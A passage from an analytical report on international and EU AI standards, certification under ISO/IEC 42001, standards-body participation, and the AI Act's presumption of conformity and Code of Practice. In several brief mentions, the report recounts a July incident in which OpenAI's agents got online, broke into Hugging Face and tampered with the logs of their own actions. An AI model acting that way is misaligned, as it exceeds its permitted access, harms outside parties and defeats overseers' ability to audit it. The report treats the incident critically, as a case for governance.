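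| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditing and certification | Certification body | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | System logging | Product | Enquiry draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Unwanted bias | Model | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming | Model or product | Proposed |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Language model evaluation | Model | Preliminary in January 2026 |
| IEEE P3419 | Language model evaluation | Model | IEEE project |
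| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security | Model and product | European standard, after a 2025 specification |

ISO/IEC 22989 matters mainly because the other standards use its definitions. Its 2022 edition came out before ChatGPT, so it needs amendments on generative AI. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It sets no requirements, so a company can follow it but cannot be certified against it.

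ISO/IEC 42005 deals more directly with products. It guides an organisation through describing an AI system, identifying the people it could affect and recording likely benefits and harms. For a recruitment tool, these people would include the applicants, who did not choose to use it. A developer that does not know where its model will be deployed can do only part of this assessment, and the deployer has to do the rest.

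The planned logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the records an AI system keeps while it runs so that people can later work out what happened. These records are useful only if the system cannot alter them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, so protecting an agent's log may matter as much as what it contains.

TS 12791 deals directly with models, but only those that sort cases into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression). It covers a model that marks job applications as suitable or unsuitable, for example, but its methods don't carry over easily to a chatbot that writes a reference for an applicant.

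ETSI's standard sets out security principles for AI models and systems, from design to retirement, such as protecting the training data and the model against tampering. Of the published documents in the table, it bears most directly on how a frontier developer handles its model. But it is about attacks on AI, and a developer could protect a model's weights perfectly and still release a model that helps users attack others.

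Work on testing language models is less advanced. Indiplomacy describes Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The standard is meant to make results from different testers comparable, and it builds on testing tools that Singapore's media and technology regulator had already developed. IEEE's P3419 and SC 42's ISO/IEC 26200 also cover the evaluation of language models, so the three projects may overlap.

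Another SC 42 project, ISO/IEC 25336, is meant to guide the design of conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 7th and 11th October 2024 JTC 1/SC 42 Plenary* (2024) set up a joint group for it with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The guidance could eventually help certifiers assess AI products. For now, the certificate that AI companies advertise covers their management systems.

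### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The organisation first decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system will cover. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide staff and money. The organisation then has to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to address them, and assess the systems' possible effects on individuals and society. It must keep records, measure whether the management system works, audit itself, report the results to management and correct any problems.

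An annex lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing risk. They cover areas such as data quality, testing before release, information for users, dealings with suppliers and a way for staff to report concerns. The organisation compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability", listing the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out any others.

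For example, a bank with an AI customer-service assistant might identify the risk that the assistant gives a customer wrong advice about an overdraft. The bank would estimate how likely and how serious this is, compare the result with its own criteria and choose a treatment, such as passing all questions about debt to a human. It would name someone responsible and repeat the assessment when it changed the model. The bank, not the standard, sets the limit on wrong answers, so a more tolerant bank could meet the same standard.

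Likewise, the standard requires a frontier developer to have criteria for acceptable risk, but does not define a level of biological or cyber capability at which the developer must stop. This flexibility lets hospitals, software firms and AI laboratories use the same standard, but it also means that two certified developers may have accepted very different risks.

Management requirements can still matter for safety. Before the July attack, OpenAI failed to act on early warnings about its agents. Requiring a clear route for reporting concerns, and someone responsible for following them up, addresses that kind of failure, though it would not have fixed the flaws that let the agents get online.

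### What an auditor inspects

Certification usually begins with a document review, in which the auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability, and checks whether the organisation is ready for a full audit. In the second stage, the auditor interviews staff and examines a sample of records to find out whether the organisation does what its documents describe. At the bank, the auditor might pick one update of the assistant and ask for the risk assessment, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release.

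If the bank had skipped the assessment, the auditor would record a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement, and the bank would have to correct it. A serious nonconformity prevents certification until the bank has dealt with it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. Between audits, the certifier relies largely on the organisation to follow its own procedures.

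The auditor can ask to see test results but does not normally run tests on the model, and checks only a sample of decisions. The audit gives fairly good evidence that procedures exist and that staff use them. It gives much weaker evidence that the procedures catch the most dangerous problems, because a company can carry out a poor test on schedule and document it well.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they calculate the time an audit needs. Before then, these bodies had only the general rules for auditing management systems. According to its 2024 business plan, SC 42 was also planning guidelines for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001.

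### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic obtained its certificate before then, announcing on 13 January 2025 that it had received accredited certification "for our AI management system" (Anthropic, 2025). The certifier was Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. An outside body had therefore checked Schellman's competence, which ISO recommends but does not require. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* argues that certification only became credible with ISO/IEC 42006, in the second half of 2025. That seems too harsh on accredited certificates, though in January there was no common standard for how much an auditor had to know about AI.

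The certificate is evidence that Anthropic had a working system for managing AI risks, with policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing and reducing them. Anthropic calls this "independent validation", which is fair for the management system. Its announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can confirm that this testing takes place, but the certificate does not show that any version of Claude, Anthropic's model, passed a particular test or was safe to release.

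The certificate also does not establish that Anthropic chose the right capability thresholds. The company has its own frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes the certification as building on it. An auditor might check whether staff follow the policy where it is part of the management system. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no criteria for judging whether a threshold for help with biological weapons is too high.

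The public notices also don't specify how much of the company the audit covered. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), dated 21 October 2025, describes the standard but doesn't name a model or give a scope. Anthropic makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center. The scope matters to customers because a company can certify one department or product line and leave out another.

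IBM ties its certificate more closely to a model. Schellman certified IBM's management system for Granite, IBM's family of open models, and IBM says the process took under three months and found no nonconformities. IBM concludes that Granite "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI". This goes further than the evidence, since the standard contains best practices for managing AI and no performance requirements for models. Three months may be enough to review a company's procedures, but completing that review is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested the models.

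The certificate is also open to organisations that only use AI and have no model of their own. BCG (2026), a consulting firm, says it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to obtain it. Customers who want to know about a model's dangerous capabilities also need the developer's test results, and preferably results from someone outside the company who has repeated the tests.

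## What standards bodies can and cannot do for frontier models

Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate although no law required it. Six years earlier, the researcher Peter Cihon had argued that standards could spread through AI companies without a legal requirement, and that they might even help rival companies and governments trust each other on safety. Later research is more mixed on what standards bodies can achieve.

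### The optimistic case

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) worried that governments competing to attract AI companies might keep their rules lax, and that other governments might then relax theirs. He proposed international standards as a remedy. These would need no new institution because ISO, IEC and IEEE already had members, procedures and experience.

Cihon expected standards to spread good practice, as voluntary standards had in other fields. In 2017 companies held nearly 40,000 certificates for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, in 159 countries. They held more than 360,000 for the environmental-management standard ISO 14001, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Firms paid partly because the certificate improved their reputation with environmental regulators. These figures don't measure how many attacks or how much pollution the standards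 prevented, and Cihon conceded that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

Cihon's more ambitious argument is that standards can build trust between rival laboratories. Each would like to know what precautions the others take, but a laboratory that published everything might give away dangerous capabilities. If it instead commits publicly to a known standard, its rivals learn something about its practices without seeing its models. Cihon also thought that modest agreements on definitions and measurements could lead to stricter ones. His example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework agreement that led to the Montreal Protocol, which countries adopted and enforced worldwide.

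Trust of this kind depends on somebody checking, and Cihon accepted that companies would not follow costly safety standards without enforcement. He listed several ways to enforce them. Governments can write a standard into regulations or require it from their suppliers, as the US Department of Defense does with software. Large companies can require it from contractors, and following a standard can protect a firm in lawsuits or lower its insurance premiums. A company that must follow a rule in one large market also has a reason to want its competitors bound by it. DuPont, which made ozone-depleting chemicals, lobbied for a global ban after the United States restricted them.

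World Trade Organization rules also require member states to use international standards where suitable ones exist. This requirement has limited force because states can depart from a standard for reasons of safety or national security, and scholars disagree about whether the rules cover purely digital products.

Most of these levers take effect when a company sells a product. Cihon warned that the further an activity is from the market, the harder it is to get companies to adopt a standard for it, and he expected no safety standard for basic AI research without a deliberate effort by the field. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which involved no customer who could ask for a certificate. Cihon also observed that the leading AI laboratories were "conspicuously absent" from standards work and urged them to learn how it is done.

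### Fifty interviews about fairness

Roberts and Ziosi examined how far this promise had come true for advanced AI. They focused on harmful bias in large language models because researchers had studied fairness in AI for years and language models made the problem harder again. If a program sorts job applicants, an engineer can compare the shares of men and women it selects for interview. But no single count captures a chatbot's bias, which can appear in the reference it writes or in the career it suggests to a teenager.

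Roberts and Ziosi conducted 50 semi-structured interviews, which cover set topics but allow follow-up questions. They asked which AI standards existed, whether these suited advanced AI, and whether standards bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps. They deliberately interviewed a mix of people who wrote standards, people at competing institutions such as business consortia, and people in the governments and companies that would have to use the standards. People who write standards know the procedures best but have an interest in writing more of them, so the outsiders were an important check. Documents alone would not have been enough, because standards bodies publish very little about who proposes and drafts a standard, and there is no public dataset on who adopts one.

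The interviewees generally agreed that standards could help make language models fairer. They credited the standards bodies with a strong reputation, robust procedures, members from many countries and a record of influential standards. They also described difficulties with adoption, participation, value judgements, and the speed and complexity of the technology.

Interviews like these can reveal how a problem arises, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. Roberts and Ziosi do not report how many interviewees raised each difficulty. An ISO research grant supported their study and might have biased them in ISO's favor, though they conclude that ISO should leave the newest problems to others.

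They also say that their case is not meant to represent every issue in advanced AI, which matters to readers interested in catastrophic risk. Their findings about procedure should still apply fairly well to that area. A proposal on testing whether models can help with biological weapons would go to the same committees, with the same voting rules and costs of attending.

The findings about values in fairness standards apply less well to frontier models. Countries have different discrimination laws, but almost every government opposes chatbots that help terrorists build weapons. Governments would still disagree about how much risk to accept and who should pay for the precautions. The technical work is probably harder for frontier models than for fairness. Researchers can check a bias measure against real hiring decisions, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to check a test for catastrophic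 misuse against. Such a test may also contain information that its designers cannot safely send to 45 national committees.

### Why few companies adopt the standards

According to the interviewees, companies have adopted few international AI standards other than ISO/IEC 42001. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of documents available. When several sets of guidance exist, a company can also pick the least demanding one, which Roberts and Ziosi call forum shopping.

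Certification could give companies a reason to adopt a standard, but a certificate for a language model may lose its value as soon as the developer updates the model. Some interviewees therefore preferred to certify the organisation, although this has the limits already described for ISO/IEC 42001. Pressure from customers is also weaker than in other industries. A supermarket chain with a large market share can insist that its suppliers get certified, but the customers of a general-purpose model are spread over many industries, so few have that kind of power over the developer.

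A standard followed by a dozen or so developers would cover most frontier models, so low adoption across the whole AI industry matters less for these models than it seems. Getting those developers to accept a standard that slows them down is harder, but interviewees thought regulation could do this.

Regulation may, however, lead to different standards for different markets, where Cihon had hoped that one could serve them all. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard and the Act, it explained, differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. Members of Europe's standards bodies still voted to adopt the ISO standard by 21 to none, with five abstentions,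 according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. A company could therefore hold a certificate that satisfies its customers and still need another management system to comply with the Act.

### Who takes part

Membership of SC 42 is a poor guide to influence. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in. But interviewees also said that richer countries send much larger delegations, while members from the Global South often abstain. One estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the process, half the time ISO now allows for an entire project. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while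 civil-society experts struggle to find five.

Some interviewees said that multinational companies place experts in several national committees. When 40 countries vote, 11 votes against can defeat a draft, so a company with staff on 11 national committees has a chance to influence enough votes to block it. However, one employee does not decide a country's position.

OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from the committees, as Cihon had found in 2019. They have little commercial reason to attend, since their models do not have to work with anyone else's. For frontier safety, this may be a bigger problem than the dominance of older technology companies, because the committees lack many of the people who have tested the most capable models. Fort rates the ISO/IEC route low on expertise because the national members are general standards organisations that collect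 opinions from domestic stakeholders, and industry can capture the result if it holds most of the knowledge.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 participants in the European committee JTC 21. The committee is currently writing standards for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and frontier models are not its main subject. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the group classed 55% of the participants as representatives of companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, according to the group's questions reproduced by the European Commission (2025). The group concluded in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the standards bodies were heavily skewed towards the technology industry.

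By contrast, the Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's own survey. Both counts could be accurate. The campaign group identified fewer than half of the 300 or more experts the ITU reports, and it grouped consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the survey's results are on an internal platform. The Commission has no official figures either, and the committee's membership list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

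Neither count measures working time or influence over the text. The smaller groups hold better posts than the headcounts suggest. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these three and an environmental group a total of a little over €4 million a year for standards work on all subjects, so little of it can go to AI.

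### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about secrecy and imbalance in JTC 21. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. She asked the Commission for participation figures and its view on publishing the experts' affiliations. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how, which seemed hard to reconcile with court rulings that require "detailed monitoring".

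In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the work in detail and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. But it rejected the proposal to apply its expert-group rules, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and the committee would lose knowledge it needs.

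This is a good reason to let the companies in, but not to keep their names from the public, since naming experts' employers would exclude nobody. The Commission's other reasons are data protection, copyright and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies earn money by selling documents, so their commercial interests are a real reason to withhold drafts, but a much less convincing one to withhold a list of participants. Under the committee's code of conduct, members are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they pass on information from outside the official minutes.

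In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's role but that important questions about transparency remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. The Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it hasn't decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman had listed no outcome by late June. The inquiry has not found that companies captured the committee, but it has shown that outsiders can find out little about who writes these standards.

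### China's role

Some governments worry more about a rival state than about companies. According to Brookings (2024), the United States, China and the EU all call standards critical to their AI strategies. Brookings warns that government involvement can damage standard-setting, which works because researchers and engineers drive it. Fort describes American suspicion that China manipulates international organisations, and reports that China has used its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas infrastructure projects, to promote standards that suit it.

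There is little public evidence that China controls SC 42. In 2024 a Chinese expert headed one of its working groups, but China has one vote like every other member. Influence on early drafts is harder to judge, because the public cannot see who wrote which passage.

China has also said it wants common rules. A 2018 white paper from a standards institute under its industry ministry recommended universal principles and standards for AI safety, as Cihon reports. He adds that observers have accused China of designing some of its national standards, such as those for cloud computing, to differ from international ones and so protect its own firms. A government can want common rules and still protect its own firms, and American companies also like standards that match what they already do. Leaving China out would defeat Cihon's purpose, because two rivals cannot build trust through a standard that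 only one of them helped write.

### Whether technical committees may settle questions of rights

Members of a standards committee have to present their disagreements as technical ones. This works well for the strength of a cable, but several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that it works for fairness, and one said that the standards world had no tradition of dealing with social questions. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias avoids this problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. The committee could then agree on measurements without agreeing on what is fair. However, a tool that accurately predicts a company's past hiring decisions may also reproduce its past discrimination.

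National laws add to the difficulty. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if a protected group's success rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. If a recruitment tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 84% and the tool passes. One interviewee said that it would be illegal in the United Kingdom to deploy a system that followed a standard based on this rule.

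EU law allows private bodies to write standards that affect rights, with some controls. The legislature sets the essential requirements, the standards bodies work out the details, and the Commission reviews the result. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. This division of work dates from 1985, but for most of that time it applied to products such as machines and toys. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) claims that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. In the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

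The Commission's review does not remove this problem. The Commission says it may check that a standard meets the Act's objectives but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. It also uses a checklist to assess whether requirements leave room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. Suppose a draft allowed a recruitment tool's error rate to differ by at most two percentage points between ethnic groups. The draft would meet both criteria, but choosing two points over one or five would be a political decision, and the Act does not supply a figure. If the committee wrote "an appropriate limit" instead, each company would make that decision itself.

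The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to issue "common specifications" itself where standards for digital products cause serious political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would at least make a public institution answerable for the choice. The Commission has no such plans for now, though it may reconsider if the finished standards prove inadequate.

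A less drastic solution is to let the committee define how to measure the gap between groups and let a legislature or regulator decide how large that gap may be. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees leaned toward this view, arguing that standards should offer technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. The same division of responsibility would suit catastrophic risk. Engineers can agree on how to test whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much help a society should tolerate.

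### Thirty-six months and seventeen changes of lead

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought the standards bodies' procedures were too slow for the newest AI problems. ISO and IEC now allow a project 36 months to reach final approval. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capability index. It found that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 22 times during a 36-month project.

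The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new leading model may be only slightly better than the old one, and the same test may suit both. How often a standard's own contents go out of date matters more. SC 42's technical specification on unwanted bias, for example, came out after language models had spread worldwide, but its methods do not suit them well. Even vocabulary takes time to update. In autumn 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, SC 42's members were still voting on amendments to add generative AI to two of its basic standards.

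Openness causes part of the delay. JTC 21 received more than 1,300 comments on its draft risk-management standard and more than 1,100 on its draft quality-management standard. Companies, unions and consumer groups can still change the standards at this stage, so the comments are a sign that participation works. But interviewees said that newcomers often reopen nearly settled questions, because few people can attend every meeting. Admitting more groups can therefore slow a committee further, unless somebody pays them to attend regularly. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, along with better training.

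Defenders of the standards bodies can answer that process standards go out of date slowly, and the record of ISO/IEC 42001 supports them. SC 42 began work on it before ChatGPT, and companies can still use it for models and agents that nobody had built then, because it specifies no test that could become obsolete. But this generality makes it a weak guarantee of safety. The EU's reviewers also want harmonised standards to contain requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources, so process standards cannot cover everything the law requires.

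ISO and IEC have shorter procedures, such as the one for publicly available specifications, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that these are still slow compared with the pace of AI development. The shorter procedures also involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for a company to push its own method through. That risk is worth taking for a test method that expires after a few years and that other laboratories can try out, but it is harder to justify for a standard that sets how much danger is acceptable.

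### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi consider letting newer organisations replace the traditional standards bodies altogether. This happened with the internet, where ISO's standards had little success and engineers preferred the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common standards to connect their networks. Safety standards depend more on outside pressure, which governments already know how to apply through the traditional bodies.

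They propose dividing the subject by maturity. Standards bodies would take "trailing-edge" issues, on which experts have largely agreed, and write general standards for processes and management. Industry consortia and government testing institutes would take "leading-edge" issues and write detailed technical specifications that they could revise quickly. For a language model, an international standard might require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, while a consortium's benchmark would supply the questions and the scoring method. A shipping container needs no second layer of specifications, because a standard that gives its dimensions and strength is enough to build and test one.

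Standards bodies would need much closer ties with the organisations that write tests than they have now. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, have formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the committee's links with government testing institutes were weak.

The division fits the evidence on speed and uses the standards bodies' strengths. Fort rates the ISO/IEC route low on responsiveness but high on legitimacy. In ISO, countries without a large AI industry can vote on a draft and opponents have a right to be heard, whereas a consortium chooses its own members and does not have to hear outsiders. This advantage is smaller in practice because few civil-society groups and poorer countries can participate fully in ISO, but a consortium of developers would normally give them less of a say.

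The proposal has a serious weakness for frontier models because most of the tests that matter for catastrophic risk are at the leading edge. The traditional bodies would write the general duty to test, and others would decide what counts as passing. If a standard simply refers to a consortium's benchmark and the consortium later makes it easier, the standard becomes weaker without any country voting for the change. The committee could refer to one dated version, but then it would have to approve each update and would lose the speed it wanted. It could also set conditions for any acceptable test, for example that an independent laboratory must be able to repeat it and that the developer may not choose the passing mark. These conditions would change more slowly than the tests, so a committee could reasonably spend three years on them.

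## How a voluntary standard comes to bind companies

A company can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking the law, no matter how many countries voted for it. The standard becomes binding in practice when a legislature, a large customer or a court makes companies worse off for ignoring it. The European Union has the most elaborate system for this. Its standards stay voluntary, but companies that follow them gain a legal advantage.

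### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, must achieve and leaves much of the method to standards. Article 9, for example, requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, suggest that a standard could specify, for example, who must find the risks acceptable and how to estimate them. A food safety standard can set a maximum lead content that a laboratory can measure. Pouget et al. doubt that the AI committee will agree on similar numerical limits, because the Act covers very different systems and nobody has decades of experience with them. A company that follows the standard will still need experts to judge whether its risks are acceptable.

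The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a formal request that specifies the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date. The bodies may refuse but usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the date. Experts in JTC 21 working groups then write the draft. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. Under their code of conduct, the experts should work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if the employer who covers their travel would prefer a different text.

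A complete draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies vote and send comments from companies, unions and others in their countries. The comments often conflict, so the working group has to find a compromise or reject some of them. A country whose comments are rejected may vote against the final text. As Pouget and colleagues point out, the group can also drop a controversial passage. That helps the standard pass, but it may leave part of the Commission's request unanswered.

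If the national bodies approve the standard in a formal vote, CEN and CENELEC publish it. It has no special legal effect yet. The Commission then checks it against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the authority. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

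Suppose a national authority suspects that the maker of a recruitment tool has poor quality controls. If the firm follows a cited standard on quality management, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and the authority has to show that it doesn't. A firm that uses its own method has to show that the method meets those requirements. This takes time and legal advice, even if the method is better than the standard, so most firms will find the standard cheaper. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a quality management standard creates no presumption that the tool is accurate.

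### Late standards and a later law

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. An amended request based on the final text gave them until 31 August 2025, and they missed that too. By then the press had reported an internal timetable under which most of the standards would arrive shortly after 2 August 2026, when the first duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

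In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still comment on these drafts before the public enquiry. If the result was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

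Several committee members objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports their warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, subjects the experts had found it hard to agree on. CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry remained open to everyone and that the measures were temporary.

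The critics are right about the formal vote, because that is when countries can check how the drafters have treated their comments. Without it, a flawed clause could enter the published standard, and once the Commission had cited the standard, companies could rely on that clause until the next edition. The small drafting group is easier to defend, since others can still criticize its draft thoroughly.

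EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October. Following the standard did not yet give a company any presumption of conformity in July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything".

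EN 18286 sets out how providers of high-risk systems should organise responsibilities, documentation and control over a system from design to retirement. The Commission asked for it after finding ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. It covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. None of the other nine, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, had a cited standard when EN 18286 was cited. The EU therefore began with company procedures, and requirements closer to the product's behaviour are still to come.

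By then the legislature had also postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Its recitals cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. So the presumption attached to EN 18286 concerns a duty that does not begin until December 2027.

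The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties once standards or other guidance were ready, with the same two dates as a backstop. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties should now begin even if the remaining standards are late again. That was a sensible change. CEN and CENELEC have no power to postpone a law, but their lateness had just helped to do so, and a company that wants to avoid new duties has little reason to hurry a committee whose delays put them off. (No public evidence shows that anyone slowed the work on purpose.)

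### A code for general-purpose models

Both of the Commission's requests covered only high-risk systems. A frontier model is not itself a high-risk system, but a firm that provides a recruitment tool built on one takes on the high-risk duties. The model's developer has separate duties under Article 55 of the Act if the model has systemic risk.

The Act also allows harmonised standards for those duties, and Article 55 gives developers a presumption of conformity once one exists. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had requested one. Almost 41 months passed between the first request for high-risk standards and the citation of EN 18286. At that pace, a request made today would lead to a cited standard in about 2030.

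Until a harmonised standard is available, Article 55 lets a developer rely on the general-purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps to organise such codes. Independent experts drafted this one, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

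| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk systems so far | General-purpose models |
| Is it voluntary? | Yes | Yes |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |
| Without it | The provider must show compliance in another way | The developer must show compliance in another way |

The Omnibus confirmed this difference in July 2026 by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. According to its recitals, codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so they do not need formal approval. Developers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

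Signing therefore brings a developer practical benefits more than legal protection. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so signatories know roughly what it will ask. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under a code when setting a fine. A signatory that breaches the Code does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest evidence of compliance.

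Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. None of the large Chinese developers were on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta was still bound by Article 55 but had to devise and defend its own way of complying.

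A voluntary text can also take on some features of a statute once companies have to rely on it. The Code's eighth commitment requires a developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also adds a detailed checklist. A company's lawyers would find it hard to disregard such a document, even though the company joined the Code by choice.

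### What the Commission can enforce

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce these duties only began a year later. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

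Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time matters less for frontier models because developers replace them often.

The Omnibus also puts the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the Office can carry out inspections, make a company's promises binding and impose repeated penalties until the company complies. Splitting the model and the chatbot between two regulators would have made little sense when one company controls both.

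A more serious gap concerns models that never reach the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. The model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI kept for internal use, so the company could argue that Article 55 did not apply. The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, but this commitment has limited legal effect, which makes it a weak substitute for a legal duty when harm occurs before release.

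### Standards written into statutes

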